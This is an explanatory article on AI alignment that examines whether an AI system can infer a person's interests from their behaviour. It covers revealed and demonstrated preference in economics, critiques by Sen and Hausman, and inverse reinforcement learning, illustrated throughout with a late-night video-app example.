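# Inferring a person's interests from their behaviour as an objective for AI systems

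## What it means to take behaviour as the guide to a person's interests

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act as people want or need them to, so a system needs some way to find out what people want or need. One proposal is for the system to observe a person's behaviour, infer what the person wants, and treat the result as evidence of what is good for them, while leaving the final say over their own life to them. The proposal combines ideas from three fields. Economists worked out how to infer preferences from purchases, computer scientists later wrote algorithms that estimate goals from actions, and political philosophers study when anyone may overrule a person for that person's own good.

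Suppose someone opens a video app every night at eleven, meaning to watch for ten minutes, and closes it at midnight. An AI assistant on the same phone can see the app's history. At ten past eleven, the assistant could recommend another video, block the app, ask the person what they would like, or do nothing. Which of these would help depends on what the hour of watching shows about the person's interests, and the everyday phrase "what people want" covers several different things here.

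Suppose a person says they want to watch video clips for ten minutes, but opens the app at eleven and closes it at midnight, after about fifteen clips. The record of what they did is their *behaviour*. A *revealed preference* is a ranking inferred from that record and from the alternatives open at the time. The person could have stopped and slept but kept watching, so the inference is that they rank watching above sleep. A *stated preference* is what the person says they want, which here is ten minutes of clips. Their *interest* is whatever makes their life go better for them, and neither the record nor the statement settles what that is. The hour might ruin the next morning, or it might be the only rest in a day spent looking after small children, with the ten-minute plan mostly a product of guilt. *Personal sovereignty* is the person's authority to decide matters that are chiefly their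 own affair, such as bedtime, even if they decide badly.

The economist Murray Rothbard used a stricter notion, *demonstrated preference*, which covers only the ranking that an actual voluntary act shows at the moment of acting. The difference matters for the video app because the person chose the next four-minute clip about fifteen times, but never chose an hour of video as a whole. On Rothbard's terms, the evening demonstrates only those fifteen choices, and "prefers an hour of video to an hour of sleep" is an inference from them.

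People often say one thing and do another. In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, Stafford describes people who say they would pay more for healthy food but then order the cheap burger, or who want independent bookshops in town but buy their books online. Economists have mostly treated what people choose as better evidence of what they want than what they say. Stafford thinks this is partly right.

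### Evidence and target

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished six things an AI system might align with. The right-hand column below applies each to the video app.

| Target | What the system does | The assistant at ten past eleven |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person literally tells it to do | Blocks the app mid-clip, because the person once said "ten minutes" |
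| Expressed intentions | What the person means by the instruction | Lets the clip finish, then reminds them |
| Revealed preferences | What their behaviour shows they prefer | Recommends another video |
| Informed preferences | What they would want if rational and informed | Acts as they would wish if they knew how tomorrow will feel |
| Interests | What is best for them, objectively speaking | Helps them stop or leaves them in peace, depending on what the hour does for them |
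| Values | What it morally ought to do, by the person's or society's standards | Also considers whoever the late nights affect |

The proposal takes its evidence, behaviour, from the third row and its aim, the person's interests, from the fifth. A doctor similarly uses a thermometer reading to guide treatment, but cooling the thermometer would not cure the patient. An assistant that showed a person whatever they went on to watch would succeed by definition if revealed preference were the target, but it can be wrong when the target is the person's interests.

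Gabriel objects to revealed preferences because people choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction or because they heavily discount the future, and because people with few opportunities learn to want less. These objections nearly rule out revealed preferences as a target for AI systems, but if the preferences are only evidence of a person's interests, the objections are reasons to interpret them carefully. Gabriel also points out that no study of what people do can establish, by itself, what anyone ought to do. The proposal therefore needs a further assumption linking what a person chooses to what makes them better off, and it is only as sound as that assumption.

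A person's interest is also hard to target because nobody can observe it directly. Gabriel answers that researchers can still gather data on what people believe contributes to their well-being and on what tends to make lives go well, such as health, security, social relationships and autonomy. Including autonomy complicates the case for blocking the app. If running one's own evening is part of a good life, an assistant that forces an earlier night does some harm to the interest it is meant to serve. Sovereignty would go further and give the person the decision even where autonomy did them no good.

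Gabriel prefers principles that combine several of the six targets, because an account based on interests alone leaves open whose good counts and how to weigh one person's good against another's. These gaps matter less for an assistant that helps one person with their bedtime than for a system that serves a whole society.

### From behaviour to action

An assistant that works this way has to get through a chain of steps:

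observed behaviour → behavioural model → estimated wants → objective → action → changed behaviour

Suppose a person's history shows an hour of viewing on 28 of the last 30 nights. To infer what the person wants, the assistant needs a behavioural model, meaning an assumption about how wants turn into actions. The same history fits three different models. If people always take the option they like best, the person wants the hour. If people usually take the better option but make random slips (an assumption called noisy rationality), the conclusion is the same, because random slips are unlikely to produce the same choice on 28 of 30 nights. If autoplay makes stopping harder than starting, the person may want to watch for ten minutes but fail to stop.

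Next the assistant needs an objective, which specifies what to do with the estimate. It might satisfy the estimated want as fully as possible, or do so only within limits, such as never blocking an app unless the person has asked for it. Sovereignty can enter at this point. The assistant then acts, and the person's response adds new entries to the history. If the assistant queued another video last night, it partly caused that night's long session. The central argument of *Constructive Alignment* (2026) is that interacting with a system helps to construct people's preferences, so the system helps to produce the signals it was built to optimise.

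Two terms from machine learning make the middle of the chain more exact. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a *policy* as a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each situation, or state. A *reward function*, r(s, a), scores taking action a in state s. A rational decision-maker picks the policy with the highest expected total

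r(s₀, a₀) + β r(s₁, a₁) + β² r(s₂, a₂) + …

where β, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Say one more clip is worth 1 tonight and costs 2 in tiredness tomorrow. With β at 0.9 the total for watching is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, and the best policy closes the app. With β at 0.4 it is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the best policy plays the clip. The reward function has not changed, only the weight on tomorrow.

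Inverse reinforcement learning reverses this calculation by starting from the behaviour and looking for a reward function that would explain it. A designer could instead skip the reward function and have the system copy the policy, which machine-learning researchers call imitation learning. Copying doesn't require assuming that the person acts well. But an assistant that copied this person's policy could only watch videos in their place. Someone who wants help needs the assistant to do things they have never done, which requires some idea of what they want.

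What the system has learned can then be used in two ways. A *training objective* adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to everyone. Rawat and Rust's main example is Google Maps, where Barnes and colleagues used a model with 360 million parameters to estimate travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published use of the technique. An *inference-time objective* is a goal that a trained model pursues for one user, based on what it has learned about that user. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 a list of one person's past choices and had it choose on that person's behalf, without changing its parameters.

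In the video example, the app's recommendation model may have trained on the viewing time of millions of people, while the assistant reads one person's history and decides what to do tonight. Training still affects the assistant's decision, because it shapes how a model weighs evidence. Ellis and Huang found that when a model saw both a person's choices and their written instructions, and the two conflicted, Claude favoured the instructions 67 percent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49 percent of the time. An assistant built on Claude might therefore hold the viewer to their ten minutes more often than one built on GPT-5.4, even if neither developer had considered such cases.

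### From economics to machine learning

Paul Samuelson introduced the concept of revealed preference in 1938. Economists of the time explained demand by utility, which no one could measure, and Samuelson wanted to start from consumers' observed purchases instead. From the start, the idea included drawing conclusions about welfare from choices. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, the goal was to tell from a consumer's choices whether they were better off after a change in prices, and Samuelson worked out when this is possible. The answer depends on consistency conditions called the axioms of revealed preference.

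Econometricians later extended the approach to choices that unfold over time. They wanted to predict what people would do under untried policies, and whether they would be better off. In one case that Rawat and Rust describe, Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish drivers' preferences from the cars they owned and traded under one of the world's highest car taxes. The estimates implied that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

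In computer science, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the corresponding problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which is to extract the reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They wanted machines to learn skills from experts, and they wanted a way to find out what a natural system is optimising. They also reported the central difficulty, that a large set of reward functions fits any one pattern of behaviour.

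Rawat and Rust find that the two fields developed the method independently and later converged on much the same formulas. Machine learning did, however, inherit the habit of treating values as preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) traces that habit to rational choice theory and statistical decision theory, and describes it as dominant in both the theory and the practice of alignment.

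In 2019 Russell made learning from behaviour the basis of a plan for AI in general. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates the three principles of his book *Human Compatible*: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. The economists had used behaviour to judge prices and taxes, whereas Russell proposed that machines act on what they learn from it.

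### The case for using behaviour

Russell's main reason for inferring interests from behaviour is that people cannot necessarily put their values and needs into words, so a machine that waits for a correct statement of them may never get one. In an experiment by Ellis and Huang, 267 American adults chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them, and then faced 13 new pairs. The agent matched 74 percent of a person's new choices when it worked from the earlier ones, 71 percent when it worked from the written instructions, and 65 percent when it had no information about the person. Two earlier choices were enough to equal the instructions, provided they came from the less obvious questions. Most of the gap between the two methods seems to come from how people wrote the instructions, since the match rose to 73 percent when Claude drafted them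 from the same 13 choices. People picked the agent that suited them better about as often as they would have by guessing.

The gap is small, and the written instructions did better for 28 percent of people. The more serious limitation here is that Ellis and Huang scored each agent by how well it predicted later choices. This makes sense for lotteries, where people are not tempted to act against their own interests. But this measure cannot show which kind of evidence comes closer to a person's interests when the two conflict. Ellis and Huang name present bias, the tendency to favour immediate rewards over later ones, as a case for future work.

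Behaviour is also plentiful. Apps and maps record it routinely, and Gabriel notes that a system can use it to respond in real time, without stopping to ask. Behaviour also involves giving something up. A person loses nothing by saying "ten minutes", but loses most of an hour's sleep by watching until midnight, and a supporter will say that people who give something up for a thing must want it. Economists trust choices over statements for this reason, and it is a fair reason to distrust statements that require no sacrifice. But the lost sleep shows only that something moved the person strongly, which could be a habit they would gladly lose rather than a want.

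The proposal also has a political appeal, because it seems to spare the designer from deciding what is good for other people. Russell wants technologies that respond to human values "whatever they are", and a company with a billion users has good reason not to build its own idea of a sensible bedtime into the product. But the proposal removes only some of these decisions, because someone still has to choose the behavioural model. In the video example, that choice alone determined whether the inferred preference was for an hour or ten minutes. Doubts have come from close to Russell's own circle. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which he founded at Berkeley, publicised an article on recommender systems by Jonathan Stray, Luke Thorburn and Pri Bengani, on which several CHAI researchers had given feedback. CHAI's *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022) summarises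 the article as saying that watching someone's choices cannot tell us what they want or what is best for them.

Most AI systems in wide use already rest on a related assumption. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes it as the belief that a system which behaves in line with human preferences will also behave in line with human values. However, much of the data used to train those systems consists of people's comparisons of one model answer with another. These ratings are stated preferences and show little about how the raters live.

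### Behaviour and sovereignty together

No single canonical system combines demonstrated preference with personal sovereignty. Rothbard held both ideas, but he was writing about markets and law and did not design a machine. *A defense of Austrian welfare economics* explains how he rebuilt welfare economics on demonstrated preference and the unanimity rule, better known as the Pareto criterion, under which a change is an improvement only if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. An essay from the Property and Freedom Society traces his philosophy of law to self-ownership.

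Russell's principles describe a machine, and they set aside no area in which the person's decision always stands. A system that followed them would defer to the person while it was unsure what they wanted. Once it was confident that the person preferred sleep, it would have a reason not to block the app only if the person also preferred not to be overruled by anyone.

*A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment* (Suleymanov, 2026) applies the method to an AI agent's own choices. It models them as a mixture of two rankings, the user's and the AI's, and shows that an observer can in general recover how similar the two are, even from the AI's choices alone. That would help someone check whether an assistant was serving them, but it would give them no authority over it. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) uses the phrase "preference sovereignty" for a design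 principle for online fashion shops. The shop would keep a customer's written requirements separate from their editable tastes, their passing circumstances and the system's own suggestions, and would rule out some grounds for inference. The expected benefit, fewer breaches of customers' firm requirements, is still a hypothesis.

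## What a choice shows about preference

An assistant that learns from behaviour needs a rule for inferring what a person preferred from what they chose. Economists have developed two such rules. Samuelson's gives a ranking that can predict new choices, provided the person's wants stay the same. Rothbard's does not assume that wants stay the same, and it supports almost no conclusions about choices the person has not yet made.

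### Revealed preference and its axioms

A shopper has 9 dollars a week for bread and milk. In the first week a loaf costs 2 dollars and a carton costs 1, and the shopper buys four loaves and one carton, written (4, 1). One loaf and four cartons, (1, 4), would have cost 6 dollars. The shopper could have afforded that basket but chose the other, so revealed preference theory ranks (4, 1) above (1, 4). In the second week the prices swap.

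| Week | Prices (loaf, carton) | Cost of (4, 1) | Cost of (1, 4) | Shopper buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 9 | 6 | (4, 1) |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 6 | 9 | (1, 4) |

By the same rule, the second purchase ranks (1, 4) above (4, 1), which contradicts the first.

Let p·a be the cost of basket a at prices p. If a shopper buys a when p·a ≥ p·b, the purchase shows that they prefer a to basket b. If b costs more than a, the purchase doesn't show which basket they prefer, because they may have wanted b but been unable to afford it.

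Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, someone who buys a when they could afford b never buys b when they could afford a, which rules out the contradiction in the table. The axiom compares baskets only in pairs, so it may not rule out a circle in which purchases rank A above B, B above C and C above A. The generalised axiom rules out circles too, by requiring that if a chain of purchases leads from a down to b, the shopper never buys b at prices where a would have cost strictly less. The requirement says "strictly" because a person who likes two baskets equally may buy either when they cost the same.

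In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved what a record that passes this test guarantees. A finite list of purchases satisfies the generalised axiom exactly when some utility function, a rule that scores every basket, makes each purchase the best one the shopper could afford. The function can always be continuous, increasing (more is better) and concave (roughly, extra units add less and less). To find out whether one exists, look for a score uᵢ for each purchase xᵢ, and a positive weight λᵢ, such that for every pair of purchases

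uᵢ − uⱼ ≤ λⱼ (pⱼ·xᵢ − pⱼ·xⱼ)

For the shopper in the table, one inequality is u₁ − u₂ ≤ −3λ₂, so the first basket must score lower than the second. The other is u₂ − u₁ ≤ −3λ₁, so the second must score lower than the first. No scores satisfy both inequalities. If the shopper had instead bought (7, 1) in week two, which also costs 9 dollars, that basket would have cost 15 dollars at the first week's prices, and the second inequality would become u₂ − u₁ ≤ 6λ₁. With both weights set to 1, the inequalities then hold if the second basket scores between 3 and 6 more than the first, as with scores of 0 and 4.

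When a record of purchases passes the test, the theorem guarantees only that at least one stable ranking fits it. Usually many do, and a person can pass without having consulted any ranking, since a record with a single purchase always passes.

Samuelson had wanted to do without utility, but his programme eventually produced a way of calculating it. As Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, his weak axiom recovered only some of the restrictions that utility theory placed on demand. Hendrik Houthakker recovered the rest in 1950 with a stronger axiom, and Afriat then showed how to construct utility functions from a finite set of choices.

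### Rothbard's stricter notion

The shopper in the table bought more of whichever good had become more expensive. The shopper may have had children visiting in the second week, or gone off bread. Rothbard (1956), in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, objected that Samuelson's method does not allow for such changes because it treats consistency and constancy as the same thing. Consistency means that a person's ranking at one moment contains no circles, while constancy means that the ranking stays the same over time. Only inconsistency could be irrational, and two purchases a week apart cannot show it. On Rothbard's view, the shopper preferred different baskets on different days, which needs no further explanation.

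Demonstrated preference is preference inferred from a person's actual choices. If someone spends an hour at a concert rather than a film, they ranked the concert higher when they chose it. If they spend five dollars on a shirt, they ranked the shirt above any other use they could have found for the money.

The ranking is ordinal, so it orders options without measuring the distance between them. The economist Lionel Robbins had said that he could judge such distances, since he preferred a Rembrandt to a Holbein by much less than he preferred the Holbein to a Munnings. Rothbard replied that no choice between paintings shows this, though sums of money can be ranked alongside them. If a buyer would pay $10,000 for the Rembrandt, $8,000 for the Holbein and $20 for the Munnings, many more sums fall between the Holbein and the Munnings than between the Rembrandt and the Holbein. But willingness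 to pay is hypothetical until the buyer hands over the money, which weakens the reply.

Rothbard also denied that action can show indifference, because someone who tosses a coin between two equally good options still takes one. He rejected questionnaires as evidence too, since people value things differently when talking about them than when choosing, and may be lying. An assistant built on this view would have to ignore the viewer who says "ten minutes".

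In the Mises Institute's *Misunderstanding Demonstrated Preference*, David Gordon interprets the concept even more narrowly. He argues that demonstrated preference concerns only the options in front of a person at the time, not how the person would rank whole states of the world. He is answering a critic who brought up a prude who would most like an otherwise free society with a ban on pornography, but who never gets the chance to choose one.

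### From choice to welfare

Rothbard wanted this thin notion to support conclusions about welfare. The argument for voluntary exchange, in the part of the essay called *Welfare Economics*, has these steps:

1. People act to get whatever they rank highest among the options they see.
2. Each party to a voluntary exchange could have refused it.
3. So each party ranks the exchange above refusing, and expects to be better off for it.
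4. Nobody else has acted on a preference against the exchange, so there is no evidence that anyone loses.
5. With gainers and no known losers, voluntary exchange passes the Unanimity Rule, so it raises social utility.

Step 3 concerns only expectations, so later regret does not count against it. Step 4 is more contentious, because an envious neighbour might well suffer from other people's bargains. Rothbard disregards this envy because the neighbour expresses it only in words, which might be a joke or a lie.

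The companion argument, about coercion, goes like this:

1. Two people are willing to trade, and a government forbids it under threat of violence.
2. Without the threat they would have traded, and each would have expected to gain.
3. So the ban makes both of them worse off.
4. The officials chose to impose the ban, so they gain.
5. Nobody can weigh one person's gain against another's loss, so economists can never say that the ban raised social utility.

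Rothbard argued that a forced trade cannot raise social utility, because at least one party would have refused it. Taxes are forced payments and fund everything a government does, so he concluded that no act of government can ever raise social utility.

The problem is the second step. The forbidden trade never happened, so nobody demonstrated a preference for it. *Demonstrated preference* (thiagovscoelho, 2025), a blog post that tries to make the theory explicit, finds that voluntary behaviour alone cannot show that aggression harms its victim. The argument also needs the premise that people demonstrate, at every moment, a preference for keeping undisturbed whatever they legitimately own and are not giving up. A man would then be demonstrating a preference about a shed 300 miles away that he has not thought of in years, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people show their preferences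 by acting. And if a weapon destroyed the shed in an instant, he would have no moment in which to demonstrate an objection, so by the theory's own standards the weapon would be harmless.

The same post points out that declining a trade is also voluntary, so the argument shows that people benefit from declining just as it shows that they benefit from trading. Because rankings don't measure how much someone prefers one option to another, the argument cannot show that trading benefits people more.

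The added premise also needs an account of who legitimately owns what. Megger (2024), in *Demonstrated preference in the Austrian economic analysis*, illustrates this with two cases. In the first, Ann lends Bob her bike, and Bob then threatens to destroy it unless she pays him ten dollars. If coercion means interfering with what someone physically controls, Bob is not coercing Ann, because he has the bike. In the second, Ann steals Bob's wallet and Bob threatens to hit her unless she returns it. Under the same definition, Bob is coercing Ann. Defining coercion in terms of property rights reverses both verdicts, as most people would want, but it requires an ethical theory of property, and Rothbard had said that his conclusions required no ethical judgment.

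### The dispute among Austrian economists

Wysocki and Dominiak (2023), in *How Does Justice Relate to Economic Welfare?*, press this point with three cases. In one, a highwayman says "your money or your life", and the victim pays, demonstrating a preference for paying over dying. The victim benefits relative to dying but loses in absolute terms, because never meeting the highwayman would have been better. In another, a blackmailer demands a million dollars to keep a secret. The victim again gains by paying but would have been better off left alone, yet Rothbard and his followers consider the payment voluntary because they hold that gossip violates nobody's rights. Robbery therefore benefits its victim if relative benefit is enough, while some voluntary exchanges do harm if the test is absolute benefit.

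In the third case, by contrast, a man has a broken fridge in his yard that would be expensive to remove. He is delighted to see a thief carrying it off and decides not to interfere. The thief has violated his rights but left him better off, and the man has demonstrated the benefit by choosing not to stop him.

Fegley and Israel, in *A defense of Austrian welfare economics*, reply that Rothbard never meant to compare a person's level of utility across situations. A choice shows only that, at that moment, the person ranked the option they took above the ones they gave up. Someone who buys an apple for a dollar gains from the purchase even if they would have preferred a banana but nobody was selling one. In the fridge example, an observer who sees the man do nothing cannot tell whether he is pleased, frightened or lazy. If the example stipulates that he is pleased, he has in effect let the thief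 have the fridge, and no violation took place.

Block (2025), in *Rejoinder to Wysocki and Dominiak on Blackmail Law*, defends relative benefit with more everyday examples. A man pays his neighbour to trim a tree that blocks his view. Another buys his girlfriend's little brother a cinema ticket to be rid of him for an evening. Both men would have preferred to have no tree or brother in the way, but both gain from the deal. Block also grants that handing money to a robber leaves both sides better off than a shooting would.

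The examples are persuasive, but the concession gives Wysocki and Dominiak most of what they need. If choice alone shows a benefit in both the robbery and the tree-trimming, something other than choice has to distinguish them. Fegley and Israel say openly that this is a theory of justice and property, which they call the logical prerequisite of welfare economics. They say Rothbard took it for granted in 1956. Slenzok and Dominiak, who are critics of the Austrian school, argue similarly in *Is the Austrian School Value-Free?* that the school's basic concepts depend on Rothbard's libertarian political theory.

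The fridge example also applies to software. If autoplay starts the next clip and the viewer lets it run, the log records that the viewer did not stop it. Ludwig von Mises, Rothbard's teacher, counted omissions as actions, which would make letting the clip run a choice. But Fegley and Israel's first reply applies here too, because one cannot tell from the log whether the viewer wanted the clip or was too tired to reach for the phone.

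Megger sorts the possible meanings of demonstrated preference into five, and thinks that only the last withstands criticism.

| What the concept might mean | Megger's assessment |
|---|---|
| A way to find out what a particular person wanted | Fails. An observer who knows nothing of Christianity sees a priest pour water on a baby's head, and cannot tell why |
| Preferences that people express only in voluntary acts | Fails. A robbery victim who pays also acts on a preference, for life over money |
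| The only preferences that exist | Fails. People know by introspection that they want things they never pursue |
| The only preferences that economics may consider | Poorly supported. The usual reason is that action makes preferences certain, but observers can be wrong about those too |
| The only preferences that affect the economy | Holds. Prices and demand come from what people do |

The fourth reading is probably the one Rothbard intended, and Megger gives an example of what it leaves out. Everyone in a village would rather breathe clean air and would pay a little more for cleaner heating. Each burns rubbish anyway because they expect the others to keep doing so. If only demonstrated preferences count, the villagers do not value clean air enough for there to be a problem. The fifth reading avoids that conclusion, but it is a claim about causes, not about who is better off, so it cannot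 support Rothbard's welfare economics.

### Commitments, menus and beliefs

Amartya Sen's objections apply to Samuelson's version as well as Rothbard's. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) criticised economists for giving each person a single ranking and expecting it to represent their interests, their welfare, what they think should happen, and what they actually do. These can differ. Sen distinguished sympathy, where another person's suffering makes one feel worse, from commitment, where one acts on principle even though it leaves one worse off. A woman who spends her Saturdays with a difficult uncle may do it out of duty and enjoy none of it. Her choice is good evidence of what she will do next Saturday but poor evidence of what is good for her, and an assistant that confused the two might find her more obligations of the same kind.

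Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, used the prisoner's dilemma to argue that people's choices may not reveal their preferences. Each of two prisoners gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get lighter sentences if both stay silent than if both confess. Two prisoners who stay silent on principle behave as if each cared more about the other's sentence than their own, so an observer who inferred their preferences from their behaviour would get them wrong.

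Choices also depend on what else is on offer. In Sen's best-known example, a dinner guest takes an apple when the bowl holds two, but takes nothing when it holds only one, because it is rude to take the last. The first choice implies that the guest prefers an apple to nothing, and the second implies the reverse, which breaks the weak axiom. Yet nobody who knows about table manners would find the guest inconsistent. Sen (1993) concluded more generally in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims, values or norms.

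The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that an observer can infer preferences from behaviour only if they already know the person's beliefs, because what a choice shows depends on what the person thought they were choosing. Beck illustrates this with Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because he believes it is avocado cream. Anyone who inferred that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would be bad at predicting what he will choose to eat next. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) argues that the term "revealed preference" is unclear enough that economists should abandon it. He thinks economists were right to want testable theories but wrong to conclude that they must avoid talking about states of mind. The mistake is clearest in game theory, where a player's move depends on what they expect the other players to do.

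In *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, Berneman (2016) argues that a person's choices may not reveal their preferences even when their beliefs are known, because belief and preference may both be necessary for a choice without being sufficient for it.

### How economists reply

One common reply is that "preference" in economics is a technical term for a pattern in what people choose, and makes no claim about their minds. An economist can tell a waiter that she prefers red wine, in the ordinary sense, and use the technical sense at work without contradicting herself. The philosopher Johanna Thoma, whose defence Beck discusses, adds that economists who make no claims about the mind can apply their theory to people who decide in very different ways, without waiting for psychologists to agree. Beck answers that a theory of preferences as mental states has the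 same advantages, provided it defines those states by what they do rather than how the brain produces them. Beck also repeats an older objection that economists often use preferences to explain choices, which preferences cannot do if they are only patterns of choice.

Economists can reply to the objection that choices reflect beliefs as well as preferences by noting that standard consumer models assume people know what they are buying. That assumption is acceptable for bread and milk, but it is a strong one for someone who taps a video because of its thumbnail.

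The problem of menus has a neater answer, which is to describe the options in more detail. In one of Thoma's examples, a person drinks coffee one day and tea the next because she has an important meeting on the second day and wants steady nerves. Her choices look inconsistent if the options are described only as "coffee" and "tea", but not if they are described as "coffee on a quiet day" and "tea before a meeting". In the same way, the last apple in the bowl is a different option from an apple with another beside it.

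Describing options more finely works, but if the descriptions are fine enough, no option ever comes up twice, so a record of choices can't be inconsistent with any axiom or be used to predict anything. Someone has to decide which differences matter, which requires knowing, for example, that meetings make this person nervous or that guests care about manners. Sen made the same point in 1993, and the economists have no way around it that relies on choices alone.

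The ranking can also include commitment. A utility function with a term for duty would predict what the niece does on Saturdays well, but it would no longer measure how well her life is going. That matters less to an economist who wants only predictions than to an assistant trying to serve her interests.

### What each notion gives an AI designer

An assistant built on Rothbard's notion could infer that the viewer preferred this clip, at this moment, to whatever else they had in mind, but not that they will want another tomorrow or would like a different app. It could carry out the current choice and then ask again, so it would be hard to misuse but not very helpful.

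The looser notion is used for prediction. Beck quotes the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, who describe the usual procedure as fitting a utility function to the choices people have made and then assuming that they will maximise the same function when they face new options. Even the shopper's first purchase allows a prediction. If their wants stay fixed and they spend all 9 dollars in the second week, the generalised axiom implies that they will buy fewer than three cartons of milk. In the first week they could have afforded any basket with three or more, but they chose (4, 1), which has since become cheaper.

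The shopper bought four. An assistant that had ordered the groceries in advance would have got them wrong, and nothing in its record of the first week would have indicated this. Rothbard concluded from cases like this that no valid theory can assume constant wants. That seems too strong for a designer's purposes, because an assumption can be false in general and still be useful for some choices over some period. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, people's earlier choices helped an agent predict their later ones, so those preferences were at least stable enough to be useful.

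Before relying on a person's past choices, a designer can use Afriat's test to check whether a single fixed ranking could explain them all. A failure rules that out, but it doesn't show whether the person's wants changed, they made a mistake, or the designer described the options too coarsely. Even a pass is weaker evidence of a fixed ranking than it sounds, especially if the history is short or the person never faced a choice that could have exposed a contradiction.

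## Estimating what a person wants from noisy choices

Two contradictory purchases are enough to fail Afriat's test, and few people's records are free of contradictions. Algorithms that learn from behaviour usually allow for this by assuming noisy rationality, in which people make random mistakes. This assumption has a standard formula, which lets a system learn from a contradictory record and quantify its confidence.

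### Noisy rationality

Let v(c) be how much a person values option c. Under noisy rationality, they choose c with probability

P(c) = exp(β v(c)) / Σ exp(β v(c′))

where the sum runs over every option on offer, and β measures how reliably the person picks what they value. (In the video example β stood for the weight on later rewards. From here on, that weight is γ.) At β = 0 the person chooses at random, so their choices carry no information. As β grows, they become less and less likely to pick anything but the best option, and the formula turns into the rule of revealed preference.

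Suppose an assistant thinks it equally likely that tea is worth 1 more to a person than coffee or that coffee is worth 1 more than tea. If β is 1, a tea-lover picks tea with probability e/(e + 1), or 73 percent, and a coffee-lover picks it 27 percent of the time. Each time the person chooses tea, the assistant applies Bayes' rule and multiplies its odds that they prefer tea by the ratio of these probabilities. The ratio is e^β, which is about 2.72 when β is 1 but only 1.11 when β is 0.1.

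| Tea choices in a row | Chance that the person prefers tea, β = 1 | The same, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 52% |
| 2 | 88% | 55% |
| 3 | 95% | 57% |

At β = 0.1 the assistant would need to see the person choose tea thirty times in a row to reach 95 percent. If the person followed three teas with a coffee, the estimate at β = 1 would drop back to 88 percent. An assistant that assumed perfect rationality would then have to reject both hypotheses.

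Both columns show the same three cups and differ only in the assumed β. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer one justification for the formula. If an observer knows only that a person's choices are, on average, within some distance of the best available, the formula gives the most random pattern of choices that fits, and so adds the fewest further assumptions. A larger distance means a lower β.

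That defence of the formula is reasonable if the person's mistakes are random. But if the coffee machine at work is broken, the person will have tea every day, and the assistant will become more confident in the wrong answer each day.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Most of what people do takes more than one choice, so inverse reinforcement learning extends the tea calculation to sequences of actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes the problem in general terms. The algorithm takes a record of behaviour, a description of the setting (its situations, the available actions and where each action leads), the weight γ on later rewards, and a behavioural model. It then searches for reward functions that would have led the person, under that model, to behave as they did, and returns either one reward function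 or a probability for each of many.

Ng and Russell (2000) modelled the person as perfectly rational. Each observed action must then have a long-run total reward at least as high as that of every alternative, which gives a set of inequalities. A reward function that is zero everywhere satisfies all of them, because it makes every action equally good. To choose among the reward functions that fit, Ng and Russell preferred those under which the observed behaviour beat its alternatives by a wide margin.

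In 2007 Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir replaced perfect rationality with noisy rationality, which turned the search for a reward function into a Bayesian update like the one in the tea example. The value of an option is now Q(s, a), the expected total reward from taking action a in situation s and acting perfectly afterwards. In the video example, one more clip added 1 to tonight's reward and took 2 from tomorrow's, so with γ = 0.9 playing it had a total of −0.8, compared with 0 for closing the app. A noisily rational viewer with β = 1 would play such a clip 31 percent of the time. If each clip were a separate decision, they would play fifteen in a row about once in 40 million evenings. If a viewer did this on 28 nights out of 30, the algorithm would reject that reward function in favour of one in which the clips are worth more or the tiredness matters less.

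Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced the maximum-entropy method in 2008. Say the algorithm has a record of someone's train journeys and describes each route by its features, such as its length in minutes and its number of changes. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the algorithm finds the weights like this:

1. Guess a set of weights.
2. Work out how often a noisily rational traveller with those weights would take each route.
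3. Compare the average features of the predicted journeys with those of the real ones.
4. If the real journeys have fewer changes than the predicted ones, lower the weight on changes, and adjust the other weights in the same way.
5. Repeat until the averages match.

Ziebart's 2010 version assumes that the traveller maximises their expected reward plus a bonus, α, for each unit of randomness in their choices. Skalse and Abate defend this as a rough model of people with limited attention. For example, the traveller might have to choose between a direct route and one with several changes that is slightly faster if they make every connection. A perfect planner takes the faster route, but someone who knows they might miss a train takes the direct one. The bonus favours plans like the direct route, which leave room for error.

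Most current algorithms use one of three models of the person: perfect rationality, noisy rationality or an entropy bonus. In each, the person pursues a fixed reward more or less competently, and no record of their behaviour, however long, fully determines that reward.

### Corrections, instructions and tidy rooms

A designer can apply the same formula to behaviour that does not look like a choice. Jeon and colleagues do this by specifying the set of options the person had, which may be only implicit, and a rule, called a grounding, that translates each option into something a robot could do. The rule is needed because the reward function scores only the robot's behaviour.

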